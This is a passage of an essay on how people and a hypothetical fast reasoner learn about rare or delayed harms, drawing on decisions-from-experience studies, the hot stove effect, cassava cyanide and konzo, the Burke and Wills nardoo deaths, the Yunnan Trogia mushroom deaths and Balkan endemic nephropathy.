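People respond differently to a rare danger depending on whether they read the odds or learn them by trial. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev compared the two in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). One group read descriptions of two options, including the probabilities. The other group saw two unmarked buttons on a screen and could sample each as often as they liked, free of charge, before making one choice that counted. The table shows how many people in each group chose the gamble in three of the six problems.

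| Gamble | Alternative | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 points | Certain loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 points | Certain win of 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 points | Certain win of 3 | 48% | 20% |

In each case, people who sampled acted as if the rarer outcome mattered less. The first problem is the most relevant to a newcomer, because sampling doubled the share of people who accepted the risk of a rare but serious loss.

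Part of the reason is that people sampled so little. They typically stopped after about 15 draws, or seven or eight per button. With a 10% risk, seven draws have a 48% chance of showing no loss. Someone who has seen only zeros from one button and a loss of 3 every time from the other has good reason to choose the first. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that small samples explain most of the result, because a standard theory of choice predicted people's decisions fairly well when applied to the frequencies they had actually seen.

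Later experiments suggest there is also a smaller bias. In 2009, Ungemach, Chater and Stewart made sure people saw each outcome exactly as often as its probability implied. The difference between reading and sampling shrank but did not disappear. In 2018, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig combined many such studies, with more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. They found that small samples were the largest cause of the difference, but some of it remained when people had seen representative samples. The difference also depended on the type of problem, and was larger when one option was certain.

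A fast reasoner could avoid the remaining bias by weighting each draw correctly. It would also take more draws when they carried no penalty, and it would know how little it can infer from a short record. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, a reasoner that sees seven draws without a loss can't rule out a 35% chance of a loss on each draw at 95% confidence. But when each draw is a meal that might kill it, it can't safely take more. If it has never seen the rare outcome, it also can't tell from the record whether the loss would be 32 points or 32,000.

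### The hot stove effect

A learner can also come to fear something harmless. Mark Twain wrote that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) named the *hot stove effect* after this remark. A learner that avoids whatever went badly stops getting information about it, so it never finds out if the bad result was bad luck. But if something went well by luck, the learner tries it again and soon discovers its mistake.

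Suppose a newcomer can eat one of two foods each day. A root is always worth 5 points. A fruit is worth 10 points on four days out of five, but on the fifth it causes a stomach ache and is worth −5. The fruit is the better choice because it averages 7 points. The newcomer tries each food once, and from then on eats whichever has the higher average so far, choosing the fruit if they are equal.

One newcomer in five gets a stomach ache from the first fruit and never eats another. Some others give up later, after an unlucky run. For example, a good first fruit and a bad second one average 2.5, which is below the root's 5. Exactly half of all newcomers permanently give up the fruit, which is the better food.

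Now suppose the fruit causes a stomach ache on two days out of five, so that its average is only 4 points and the root is better. Newcomers who start with a few good fruits will keep eating them, but the aches will eventually bring the average below 5, and they will all switch to the root. Learning by trial therefore corrects all mistakes in favor of the fruit and none against it.

Much of this comes from the newcomer's simple rule, and a fast reasoner could use a better one. Suppose it knows that the fruit is equally likely to be a good kind, which causes aches one day in five, or a bad kind, which causes them three days in five. After an ache from the first fruit, there is still a 25% chance that it is the good kind. Eating another would score 2.5 points less on average than eating the root. But if the fruit is good, the reasoner could gain 2 points a day for the rest of its life, so with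 1,000 days left it should try again. It would give up only after a worse run of aches, so it would abandon a good fruit much less than half the time.

It could still make the mistake. The economist Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that even a learner that experiments optimally may settle permanently on the worse of two options. The mistake is much more likely if the fruit may be lethal. If the bad kind also killed one eater in ten, a reasoner that had survived one stomach ache would face a 7.5% risk of death from the next fruit. Stopping there would be sensible, even with a one in four chance that the fruit was the good kind.

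Fazio, Eiser and Shook found the same pattern in people in 2004, using a computer game about eating beans. The beans differed in shape and number of speckles. Some kinds gave the player energy and others took it away, but players learned a bean's effect only if they ate it. By the end, they recognized the bad beans better than the good ones, because they had avoided some good beans and never found out that they were good. This difference disappeared when the game also showed players the effect each refused bean would have had.

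## Historical records of poisonous foods: cassava and nardoo

Researchers cannot ethically feed people a slow poison for years to see whether they notice, but the history of cassava offers some evidence. More than 750 million people rely on this starchy root, which can contain enough cyanide to kill. It has paralyzed thousands of people in Africa, yet people in the Amazon have lived on highly poisonous varieties for thousands of years with no known cases of this paralysis. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues from this contrast that tradition can protect people from dangers that no individual would detect.

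### A shortcut that seems to work

The University of Notre Dame teaching page *How should people approach traditions?* reprints the argument from Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. His main example is the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon, who grow "bitter" cassava, the more poisonous kind. It yields well on poor soil, partly because its cyanide keeps pests away. Tukanoan women scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, starch and fiber. They boil the liquid to make a drink, but leave the starch and fiber to stand for two more days before baking them. The work takes about a quarter of their day.

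Henrich imagines a mother who wants to save time preparing cassava. She assumes the processing is meant to remove the bitter taste, so she tries skipping some steps and finds that a much shorter method works. According to Henrich, boiling the roots alone reduces the bitterness and prevents the vomiting and diarrhea of acute poisoning. Years or decades later, her family develops swollen thyroid glands, nerve damage or paralysis. By then they have eaten thousands of meals without apparent harm, so she has little reason to suspect the missing steps. Her neighbors can't warn her from experience, because people who follow the full recipe rarely see anyone poisoned.

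Henrich concludes that people in her position do better to copy the whole recipe on faith. A good recipe can spread without anyone understanding it, as long as people tend to copy their healthier and more successful neighbors. If he is right, a fast reasoner with only the mother's experience could make the same mistake, because nothing in that experience distinguishes the safe recipe from the shortcut until the harm is done.

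### What each step removes

Cassava roots store the ingredients for cyanide separately. *Chemical ecology in coupled human and natural systems* (McKey, Cavagnaro and colleagues, 2010) explains that a compound called linamarin sits inside the root's cells, while an enzyme that breaks it down sits in the cell walls. Grating or long soaking damages the cells and brings the two together, releasing cyanide that cooks can then wash out or drive off with heat.

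Boiling a whole root destroys the enzyme but leaves the linamarin intact, and gut bacteria can release the cyanide after the meal. McKey and colleagues therefore say that simple cooking doesn't make bitter cassava any safer, which contradicts Henrich's claim about acute symptoms. According to ECHO, an organization that advises farmers in the tropics, boiling whole pieces removes little of the cyanide, but boiling grated or fermented cassava removes most of it. Henrich's shortcut may therefore work for a cook who grates the roots first. A newcomer who only boiled the roots would probably get some warning, because linamarin tastes bitter.

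The anthropologist Darna Dufour and her colleagues measured the cyanide in cassava at successive stages of Tukanoan processing. Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, report that the cyanide falls at each stage until very little is left, and that most of it is gone before the final wait. According to McKey and colleagues, Amazonian methods typically remove 97% to 99% of the cyanide. A very bitter root with 500 milligrams of potential cyanide per kilogram would then retain 5 to 15 milligrams per kilogram, ignoring changes in water content. These measurements show that the recipe works, but not that anyone would fall ill if a cook left out only the final wait.

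The Tukanoans' good health doesn't show this either. Many African methods remove about as much cyanide as Amazonian ones, and foods from both continents still contain some. McKey and colleagues suggest that eating fish may also protect Amazonians, since the body needs sulfur from protein to turn cyanide into something less harmful. They found no South American studies that had measured the products of this process in people's blood or urine. Fish could therefore be a confounder in Henrich's comparison of the two continents.

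### Hours, weeks and years

Cassava causes several kinds of harm, with very different delays. Symptoms of acute poisoning usually begn four to six hours after a meal. In September 2017, people in western Uganda fell ill a few hours after eating at a funeral, and over the next three days others who had not been there fell ill after their evening meals. Alitubeera, Eyu and colleagues (2019), in *Outbreak of Cyanide Poisoning Caused by Consumption of Cassava Flour*, counted 98 cases and two deaths, and traced the outbreak to one wholesaler's flour, which had almost nine times the recommended limit of cyanide. Rats can learn to avoid a taste when illness follows it after this long, and people should be able to as well, though health workers in Uganda at first gave the patients antibiotics.

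Konzo is a permanent paralysis of the legs that mainly affects children and young women. Nzwalo and Cliff (2011), in *Konzo*, report that it comes on suddenly, usually in less than a week, after people have lived for several weeks on poorly processed bitter cassava and little protein. Henrich includes leg paralysis among the harms that emerge after years of eating cassava, which greatly overstates the delay for konzo. People can remember back several weeks, and a community that kept a diary of its meals could in principle find the cause.

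Nzwalo and Cliff count 6,788 published cases up to 2009. About half were in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and a third in Mozambique. The true number is probably much higher, since unofficial reports put the number in the DRC alone at 100,000 in 2000.

The slowest harms fit Henrich's argument much better. Kashala-Abotnes, Sombo and colleagues (2018), in *Dietary cyanogen exposure and early child neurodevelopment*, tested 114 young children, none of them on the local register of konzo patients, in a part of the DRC where konzo is common. Children whose families had more cyanide in their flour tended to score lower on tests of early development, even after the researchers adjusted for wealth and other factors. Chen and Wu (2024), in *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide*, estimate a median loss of about 2.4 IQ points among children in the DRC. The estimate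 is based on an observational result, so some unmeasured feature of poor households could account for part of it.

No parent could notice a loss of 2.4 IQ points in their own child. IQ scores vary so much between children that researchers would need about 630 exposed and 630 unexposed children for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even a fast reasoner couldn't detect it within one household, because there are too few children.

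### Why people missed the cause of konzo

Konzo appears within weeks, but doctors and villagers have often blamed something other than cassava. In 1981, it paralyzed more than 1,000 people in Mozambique's Nampula province. Health workers first suspected a virus. Hans Rosling, a Swedish doctor working there, considered polio and even chemical weapons, according to the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?*. In the Congo, some people thought the disease was a punishment for misusing a charm called konzo, which hunters used to weaken animals' legs.

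The confusion arose partly because the victims had eaten cassava all their lives, and only its preparation or cyanide content had changed. A rat that suspects unfamiliar food would also have missed the cause.

Konzo is also rare enough that most families never see a case. In three Mozambican villages where researchers looked for survivors of past outbreaks, 77 of 6,190 people had the disease. If each person's risk were independent, a household of six would have about a 7% chance of including at least one case. Because cases cluster in families, the true share of households with a case is probably lower. Families can learn from their neighbors' cases, but each has also eaten many cassava meals without harm.

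Differences in protein intake make the cause of konzo even harder to find. *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC* (Banea, Bradbury and colleagues, 2015) describes outbreaks in three countries that hardly affected people of the same ethnic group living only 5 kilometers away, who ate more animal protein, for example from fish. Someone who compared the two groups could easily conclude that cassava was harmless, since both ate it.

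Baguma, Malembaka and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Konzo Risk Factors in Three Areas Differently Affected by Spastic Paraparesis*, found a similar pattern in the eastern DRC. On the island of Idjwi, 63% of the pupils they tested had signs of high cyanide exposure, yet nobody has reported a case of konzo there. In Burhinyi, where konzo does occur, half of the healthy pupils had such signs. Poor nutrition set the konzo patients apart, affecting 82% of them but only 30% of healthy pupils from the same area. However, there were only 11 patients, and their measurements were taken after they fell ill, so paralysis may have caused some of the malnutrition.

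Konzo therefore resembles the case of two foods that do harm only in combination, and a lone household faces all four difficulties at once. A fast reasoner with records from many villages could probably identify the combination, as investigators eventually did, though they still have not settled how the combination damages the nerves.

### Drought, war and trade

In real outbreaks, people have mostly skipped processing steps because they were hungry, not to save work like Henrich's imaginary mother. During a drought, cassava often survives when other crops fail, so people eat more of it and less protein. The plant also becomes more poisonous, producing two to four times as much linamarin as usual. McKey and colleagues report that flour from markets in northern Mozambique contained about 40 parts per million of cyanide in a normal year and 100 to 200 in a drought year, compared with a recommended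 limit of 10.

This is a serious problem for the advice to copy tradition on faith. Nzwalo and Cliff say that traditional methods may no longer remove enough cyanide once drought has raised the level in the roots. A family that follows its usual recipe exactly may therefore be safe in wet years and fall ill in a dry one. People who don't know what the recipe does have no reason to process the roots for longer in a dry year.

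War has similar effects, because people who are fleeing or short of food may be unable to spend days processing cassava. It caused a large outbreak of konzo in the Mogincual district of Mozambique in 1992 and 1993. Trade can also lead people to shorten the processing. This happened in Zaire, now the DRC, when a new road to the capital made cassava a valuable cash crop, and konzo followed.

Rosling later wrote in *Factfulness* that everyone in Nampula had always known cassava needed three days of processing. But in 1981 the harvest failed and the government paid very high prices for processed cassava. Poor farmers sold everything they had, came home hungry and ate roots straight from the fields. McKey and colleagues conclude that such outbreaks come mainly from a lack of choice, and much less from a lack of knowledge. A fast reasoner would face the same choice, because waiting three days is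 safe only for someone who has something else to eat.

Missing knowledge probably mattered more when cassava was new to Africa. Traders brought the plant there about 400 years ago, apparently without all the recipes for making it safe. African farmers have since developed their own, some quite different from the Amazonian ones and just as effective. They did this fairly quickly compared with the 8,000 years or more that Amazonians have had, although nobody knows how many people cassava poisoned in the meantime.

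### What taste and sickness can teach

Mercier and Morin doubt that the Tukanoans need faith to follow their recipe. The early steps take the most work, but they have obvious benefits because they remove the bitterness and prevent immediate illness. The last step removes only a small remainder of the poison. Mercier and Morin asked Dufour whether a cook would notice its effect.

Dufour replied that the wait lets the dough ferment, which gives the bread a sourdough taste and a better texture. Tukanoans like it that way and often comment on how well a woman makes bread. Dufour added that the last steps are "costly in time, but not effort." The mother in Henrich's example would therefore save little work by skipping the wait, and her family might complain at the next meal, so her feedback would come within days instead of decades.

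Wilson and Dufour (2017), in *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop*, found that Tukanoan women choose a cassava variety mainly for the food they want to make from it. This also supports the idea that the women pay close attention to the finished food, but it doesn't show whether the taste for sour bread or the custom of waiting came first. Mercier and Morin acknowledge that people often learn to like whatever they grew up with. They suggest giving people from several cultures bread made with and without the wait, to see whether most prefer the fermented kind.

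If the Tukanoans kept the last step because they liked the taste, this would undermine Henrich's claim that they keep it out of blind faith. But taste wouldn't give a newcomer any way to discover the slow harm. Newcomers would be safer only if they happened to like sour bread, and those who preferred it fresh would have no reason to change.

People may also have begun the early processing steps to preserve the roots, since fresh cassava spoils soon after harvest while flour and bread keep. McKey and colleagues describe a hypothesis that people first grew mild varieties and processed them into food they could store. Because this also removed cyanide, they no longer had to avoid poisonous plants, and the hardier bitter varieties could spread. If so, nobody had to work out how to make bitter cassava safe, because the method already existed. Testing this hypothesis requires knowing how the sweet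 and bitter varieties are related, which researchers did not know in 2010.

There is also good evidence that people can use an effective method without knowing what it does. McKey and colleagues cite a Nigerian survey in which more than 90% of farmers and 70% of food processors did not consider cassava or its products toxic. Many people in the area ate *gari*, a cassava food whose preparation removes more cyanide than most methods. This fits Henrich's view, though not knowing about the poison could be dangerous if a drought made the roots more toxic or a trader offered a faster way to make gari.

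Some critics make the simpler objection that people learn enough from acute poisoning. Someone who vomits a few hours after eating bitter cassava can see that the food is dangerous, try longer processing and keep whatever works. This is a reasonable account of how people might have found the early processing steps, and it probably explains why few people eat very bitter roots without preparation.

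During droughts in Mozambique, such learning has made cassava less poisonous but not safe. *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages* (Nhassico, Bradbury and colleagues, 2015) reports that when cassava makes people ill during a drought, many switch from drying the roots in the sun to fermenting them in heaps. This halves the cyanide in the flour, from 100–200 parts per million to 50–100, but that is still five to ten times the limit, and people continue to develop konzo.

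Acute symptoms give people a reason to improve the recipe only until the symptoms disappear. If the dose that causes konzo over several weeks is smaller than the dose that causes vomiting after one meal, people can stop improving the recipe too early. The critics are therefore right that people can learn a good deal about preparing cassava by trial and error, but Henrich is right that this can leave them with a recipe that seems safe and isn't. His argument is strongest for small losses of IQ and other slow harms, and much weaker for konzo, which a well-informed community could trace to cassava. It hardly applies to acute poisoning.

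### A remedy without visible results

Researchers have since taught villagers an extra step called the *wetting method*. A cook mixes cassava flour with water, spreads it in a thin layer and leaves it for two hours in the sun or five in the shade. The remaining linamarin breaks down and the cyanide escapes as gas. The cook then makes porridge in the usual way.

Two trials, one by Nhassico and colleagues and one by Banea and colleagues, had very different results.

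| | Three villages in Mozambique | Six villages in the DRC |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 6,190 | 4,588 |
| People with konzo | 77 | 144 |
| Recent new cases | 5 from 2006 to 2012 | Some every year since 2000, with 29 in 2013 |
| Households using the method | 30–40% in two villages, fewer in the third | 68–94% |

Nhassico and colleagues think the Mozambican women had less incentive to use the method because they rarely saw new cases. Konzo there comes mostly with drought or war, and the last drought had been in 2005. If they are right, people can be slow to adopt a remedy when they don't see the harm it prevents, even after someone has explained the harm and shown them the remedy.

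The two trials also differed in how closely households were supervised. In the DRC, women in each village formed a committee to check that households used the method every day, and a team visited every month. The Mozambican villages had less frequent visits. Closer supervision could explain much of the difference in results, but it could also have made women more likely to say they used the method.

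Figures for individual villages give mixed support to the explanation based on visible cases. All six Congolese villages had committees and monthly visits. In the three where more than 3% of people had konzo, 83% to 94% of families used the method, compared with 68% to 78% in the other three. If use were unrelated to konzo, the three villages with the most konzo would also have the three highest rates of use about one time in 20. However, the Mozambican village with the most konzo, Cava, had the lowest uptake. The researchers had trained fewer women there and mention possible difficulties in introducing the method.

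Women in Kay Kalenge, the first Congolese village to try the wetting method, were still using it five years later, although nobody had developed konzo during the original 18-month trial. The method had also spread by word of mouth to three nearby villages. The women may have kept using it because they remembered the earlier konzo cases or because they liked the porridge. Wetting the flour removes its remaining bitterness, so cooks can taste an improvement the same day.

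Banea and colleagues also report no new cases of konzo in their six villages during the nine-month trial. This is encouraging, since they might have expected about 20 based on the 29 cases in 2013. But there were no comparison villages, and an outbreak can end by itself. The fall in average cyanide levels in the villages' flour, from between 19 and 41 parts per million to between 8 and 12, is more direct evidence.

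A fast reasoner in Mozambique could infer from past cases that konzo would probably return with the next drought, and that wetting its cassava flour and waiting a few hours was worth doing to avoid the disease. It could start before konzo paralyzed a neighbor, but it would still depend on the people who had connected konzo with cyanide and tested the remedy.

### Nardoo

The explorers Robert Burke, William Wills and John King had far less time to learn. They had crossed Australia from south to north and were on their way back in 1861 when they ran out of food at Cooper's Creek, in the dry interior. According to the BBC, the local Yandruwandha people gave them cakes made from nardoo, a fern that looks like clover. Burke then quarreled with the Yandruwandha and drove them away by firing his pistol.

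The three men found nardoo growing nearby and made their own cakes. The cakes satisfied their hunger, but the men kept getting weaker, and Burke and Wills died. King went to the Yandruwandha for help, and they looked after him until a rescue party arrived months later. The BBC says Burke and Wills died within a week of starting to make the cakes, but Wills's journal shows they had gathered nardoo for more than a month.

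In 1994, the chemists John Earl and Barry McCleary proposed that the men died of beriberi, a disease caused by a lack of vitamin B1. Nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that destroys this vitamin, which the body needs to use the energy in food. This would explain why the men wasted away even though they felt full. According to the BBC, the Yandruwandha roasted the nardoo, ground it with water and exposed the cakes to ash, and each step made the enzyme less harmful.

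The theory is plausible but difficult to confirm. The men were exhausted, cold and badly fed before they began to live on nardoo, and scurvy or ordinary starvation could also have weakened them. Wills thought their diet lacked fat and sugar. Hunger may have been a confounder, because it made them eat nardoo and could also have killed them. King's recovery doesn't settle the question, because the Yandruwandha gave him both fish and properly made cakes, and either could have saved him.

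The explorers faced a harm that was delayed, confounded with other causes and eventually fatal, though not rare, since all three of them weakened. A fast reasoner in their place would have noticed that they declined while the Yandruwandha, who also ate nardoo, thrived. The difference had to lie in the preparation, the rest of the diet, or the people themselves. Nobody knew about vitamins in 1861, and it is a separate question whether a reasoner could have worked out the preparation from chemistry alone.

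The party could have tried to find the recipe by experiment, but probably would not have found it in time. They would first have had to think of the three steps to test: roasting, adding water and exposing the cakes to ash. Including or omitting each step gives eight possible recipes. If each needed a month's trial, testing them one after another would take eight months. The three men could have tested three recipes at once, but their different states of health would have made the results hard to compare.

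The men had already learned from the cakes that nardoo could be food, but knowing only part of how to prepare a food can be dangerous. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, a blog post about Henrich's work, describes a similar mistake that Europeans made with maize. The ancient Mexicans soaked maize in water with burnt seashells, which prevents a vitamin deficiency. Europeans adopted the crop without this step. Official statistics suggest that about three million Americans later developed the deficiency and up to 100,000 died, and scientists did not identify the vitamin until 1937. These people had doctors, written records and centuries of experience, so it is not surprising that the explorers failed to solve a similar problem in a few weeks.

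If the men had asked the Yandruwandha only whether nardoo was safe to eat, they would have been told yes, and acting on that answer might have killed them. They needed to ask someone to show them how to make the cakes from beginning to end. A single demonstration could have replaced eight months of trials, even if the person giving it didn't know why any of the steps mattered. If the real problem was the rest of their diet, the men would also have had to ask what else people ate. Learning from a mentor works only while the mentor is willing to help, and Burke had driven the Yandruwandha away. Their later kindness to King suggests that they might still have helped all three men if asked in time.

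## Outbreak investigations: Yunnan mushrooms and Balkan kidney disease

Modern investigators had good laboratories and decades to work, unlike the explorers at Cooper's Creek, who had a few weeks and no laboratory. They still took almost 30 years to connect a series of sudden deaths in southwest China with a mushroom, and about 50 years to find convincing evidence for the cause of a kidney disease in the Balkans. A fast reasoner might have done better during part of that time, when either nobody had the right idea or nobody pursued it. The rest of the time, investigators were waiting for an instrument, for more people to fall ill, or for the results of an attempt to prevent the disease.

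### Sudden deaths in Yunnan

In the late 1970s, apparently healthy villagers in the mountains of northwest Yunnan began to collapse and die, often within minutes. *Clusters of Sudden Unexplained Death Associated with the Mushroom, Trogia venenata* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2012) counts 395 such deaths between 1975 and 2009. More than 90% happened in July or August, and often several people in one hamlet died within a week.

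Researchers suggested that the deaths came from heart infections, inherited heart disease, toxic metals, contaminated water, gas escaping from the ground or poisonous mushrooms. Some suspected Keshan disease, a heart condition linked to selenium deficiency. Victims rarely had a fever, which made infection less likely. Within affected families, people who were not blood relatives faced the same risk as those who were, which made an inherited disease less likely. Pathologists examined 29 victims and found no damage common to all.

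Local health officials had known about the deaths for years before a national team arrived. *Tiny mushrooms blamed for 400 deaths in SW China* (Tran, 2010) reports that they appealed to Beijing for help in 2004, while *Little White and the Three Toxins* (Cossins) credits a television documentary that aired in 2005 with bringing in the team. The investigators faced mudslides, unfamiliar dialects and families who buried their dead quickly. In their first year, they narrowed the list to three factors common to most victims: drinking surface water, emotional stress and eating mushrooms.

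In 2005, the team also carried out case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with similar people who don't, and found that picking mushrooms was a risk factor. This was useful but didn't establish that mushrooms were the cause, because someone who picks mushrooms in a forest may also drink from its streams. Nor did it identify a particular mushroom. The symptoms also seemed wrong for mushroom poisoning. Known deadly mushrooms usually make people visibly ill for a day or more as their liver or kidneys fail, but the Yunnan victims had mild symptoms or none until they collapsed.

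### Finding the mushroom

To identify the mushroom, investigators had to reach the scene of each new death while witnesses still remembered what the victim had eaten. They trained county health workers, who trained hospital staff, who trained village doctors to report any sudden unexplained death within two hours. After each report, the team interviewed witnesses, surviving relatives and healthy villagers about the victim's age. Because villages had different names for the same mushroom, interviewers showed people an album of photographs.

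In July 2006, the team investigated two clusters of deaths in villages far apart and found that the victims had eaten the same small, pale, flower-like mushroom. An expert on fungi identified it as a new species, later named *Trogia venenata*. It grows on dead trees and has no commercial value, so villagers who found it while gathering mushrooms to sell could only eat it themselves.

By the end of 2009, the surveillance system had recorded 33 deaths, 18 of them in seven clusters. Shi and colleagues compared clusters with other households, eaters with non-eaters in the same families, and affected villages with unaffected ones.

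| What they compared | Affected or exposed | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Had eaten the mushroom | 5 of 7 clusters | 0 of 31 other households in the same villages |
| Fell ill or died | 19 of 30 family members who ate it | 5 of 29 who did not |
| Mushroom grew nearby | 46 of 61 villages with clusters | 5 of 15 villages without sudden deaths |

In one of the other two clusters, investigators found the mushroom in the kitchen, but the only survivors were two small children who couldn't say whether anyone had eaten it. In the second, investigators found none in the village, and both victims, a married couple, had the same rare heart disease.

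The first two clusters pointed to the mushroom, but this could have been a coincidence. None of the 31 comparison households had eaten it, so by the rule of three, probably at most about 10% of households did. If it were harmless, the chance of finding it in both clusters would be at most about 1%. But suppose villagers choose from 50 kinds of mushroom, and a household has a 10% chance of eating each kind. Two clusters would then have about a 40% chance of sharing at least one kind by luck. The chance that five or more of seven clusters would share a kind is under 1%, so the later clusters made the evidence against the mushroom much stronger.

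The comparison within families is weaker evidence about deaths. Nine of the 30 eaters died, compared with three of the 29 others, and after adjusting for household this difference could be due to chance. Some families may also have lied about eating the mushroom, because they would have had to admit ignoring an official warning. A chemist later found one of the mushroom's poisons in the blood of a victim whose family had denied any exposure.

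### Mice and warnings

Shi, He and colleagues (2012) also tested the mushroom on mice in *Hypoglycemia and Death in Mice Following Experimental Exposure to an Extract*. They gave ten mice a large dose of extract. Seven died within three hours, and the other three died after a second dose. Ten mice given an extract of a common edible mushroom all survived the week. In another test, the poison reduced the typical mouse's blood sugar to less than a tenth of normal, which is low enough to kill.

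All four mice that received 500 milligrams of extract per kilogram of body weight survived, while all 16 that received between 1,500 and 3,000 died. The researchers estimate that the smallest fatal dose for a person is between 140 and 430 grams of fresh mushroom. The need for such a large dose may help explain why villagers had not learned to avoid the mushroom. Some knew that it caused diarrhea, but they could prevent this by eating a little at a time or drying it first. Someone who had eaten several small portions without harm would have good reason to think that a large one was safe.

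By June 2006, before it had the mouse results or had identified the mushroom, the team had warned all villages with earlier clusters not to eat unfamiliar mushrooms. In May 2008, it repeated the warning and included the mushroom's description and local names. Deaths fell from 121 in 2002–2005 to 33 in 2006–2009, and 24 of those 33 occurred in villages that had received no warning because they had no earlier deaths. In 2010 and 2011, the surveillance system found three deaths, no clusters, and no sign that the three victims had eaten the mushroom.

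The warnings weren't randomly assigned to villages, but the fall in recorded deaths is still good evidence that they worked. Surveillance became more thorough over the same period, which should have raised the count.

### Doubts about the mushroom

The mouse experiments don't match the human deaths well. Mice died within hours of a single large dose, whereas the typical victim died four days after last eating the mushroom, often after several meals of it. Relatives with milder illness showed little of the extreme fall in blood sugar that killed the mice, although doctors never managed to test victims before they died.

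An early theory blamed barium, a toxic metal, in the mushroom. McMaster University's *Killer ‘shrooms* reports tests that make this unlikely, since a 150-pound person would have to eat at least 35 kilograms of dried mushroom to get a lethal dose. Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence for Inbreeding and Genetic Differentiation among Geographic Populations*, collected the mushroom near two communities that had never reported a sudden death. People there may not eat it, or may not eat enough of it.

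Others doubt that the mushroom is the main cause. Han, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Toxicological Assessment of Trace Element Exposure in Relation to Sudden Unexplained Death*, still call the cause unclear, partly because some victims had not eaten the mushroom. They tested soil, corn and water from four affected and four unaffected villages, and suggest that too little sodium or too much chromium and manganese may play a part. With so many elements and so few villages, some differences would probably appear by chance. Wei, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Whole exome sequencing with a focus on cardiac disease-associated genes in families*, examined 25 members of 14 affected families and found seven possibly harmful gene variants that relatives shared. They had no comparison group of unaffected families, so the variants are hard to interpret.

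Heart disease could well explain some of the deaths. Any large population has occasional sudden deaths, and the mushroom grew near only 3 of the 18 villages that had only a single death. But neither genes nor soil would explain why the clusters stopped after the warnings. The mushroom probably caused most of the clusters, though exactly how it kills remains uncertain.

The investigation involved four kinds of waiting, some of them at the same time.

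| Waiting for | Period | What ended the wait |
|---|---|---|
| An idea | Late 1970s to 2005 | A national team compared victims with other villagers |
| New cases | 2005 to 2009 | Clusters from July 2006 onward shared a mushroom |
| An instrument | Little or no time | Existing tests on mice and chemical methods were enough |
| An intervention | 2006 to 2011 | Clusters stopped after the warnings |

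The first wait was by far the longest, but most of it passed before anyone investigated. The team suspected mushrooms within about a year of starting.

### Kidney disease in the Balkans

Investigators who arrived quickly in Yunnan could ask what the victims had eaten that week, but the meals that mattered in Balkan endemic nephropathy were decades in the past. Doctors first described the disease in the 1950s. It slowly destroys the kidneys of people in farming villages along the tributaries of the Danube, and many patients also develop cancer in the passages that carry urine from the kidneys. In *Balkan endemic nephropathy*, Stiborová, Arlt and Schmeiser (2016) cite estimates that about 25,000 people have the disease and 100,000 are at risk.

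Balkan kidney disease usually appears between the ages of 40 and 60, and people who move to an affected village can develop it after living there for ten years or more. One village may have many cases while the next has none, and the same is true of neighboring households. This suggests a cause in the home or the food. But only about 3% to 7% of people in affected areas have the disease, so most people who share their neighbors' way of life stay well.

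Researchers have blamed viruses, bacteria, genes and faults in the immune system, among other things. The table lists the environmental causes that Stiborová and colleagues discuss in most detail.

| Suspected cause | Reason to suspect it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ochratoxin A, a poison from mold on stored food | It damages pigs' kidneys and is common in food from affected villages | Farmers elsewhere eat similar amounts without getting the disease |
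| Toxic metals, or too little selenium | Some surveys found metals in local water and soil | Later tests found hardly any, and selenium was similar in unaffected areas |
| Compounds from coal in well water | Coal deposits lie near affected villages | One study found no difference in 16 pollutants between affected and unaffected villages |
| Aristolochic acid, from a weed called birthwort | The weed grows in wheat fields, and its seeds damage rabbits' kidneys | For decades, nobody could show that patients had consumed it |

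Maharaj, Orem and colleagues (2013) investigated the coal theory in *Organic compounds in water extracts of coal*. They soaked coal samples in water at 80 °C for five days to estimate what groundwater would wash out over several decades. Coal from affected areas released more organic compounds, and at higher concentrations, than the other samples. The experiment made it more plausible that these compounds reach wells, but it could not show that they cause the disease.

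### Why the weed hypothesis had to wait

The researcher Ivić published the weed hypothesis in 1969. He had seen birthwort growing among the wheat and found that its seeds got into the grain at harvest. When he fed rabbits flour containing the seeds, they developed kidney damage similar to the patients'. Rats that he injected with an extract developed tumors.

These experiments showed that birthwort could damage kidneys, but not that it had damaged the villagers' kidneys. Experiments on pigs soon provided similar evidence about ochratoxin. A patient who fell ill in 1969 might have eaten the harmful bread in the 1940s, and nobody had kept a sample. Villagers who ate the same bread often also shared a well and a grain store, so investigators couldn't easily separate these possible causes, and the causal hierarchy theorem suggests that more observations of the same kind might never have separated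 them. Removing birthwort from only some villages would have been a good experiment, but the results would have taken decades. Most researchers ignored the birthwort hypothesis until 1993.

That year, doctors in Belgium reported rapid kidney failure in young women who had taken slimming pills from a clinic in Brussels. Someone had accidentally replaced one of the Chinese herbs in the pills with a relative of birthwort. The women's kidneys looked very similar to those of Balkan patients, and nearly half of the women whose kidneys failed completely later developed the same type of cancer.

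The accident was unusually informative, though no ethics committee would have approved it as an experiment. The women didn't live in Balkan villages, drink from their wells or eat their moldy grain, so their cases separated the plant from most of the other suspected causes. They also took much higher doses than the villagers and developed the disease after 6 to 24 months of exposure instead of decades.

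The accident still left some doubt, because the pills contained other ingredients. Pepeljnjak and Šegvić Klarić (2010), in *«Suspects» in Etiology of Endemic Nephropathy*, note that one group of chemists found no aristolochic acid in the pills they tested. They also describe an experiment in which rats given the acid alone developed tumors but no kidney scarring, while two of four rats given the acid with the other slimming ingredients did develop scarring. Even if the plant had harmed the Belgian women, researchers still had to show that Balkan patients had consumed it.

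### A record in the kidney

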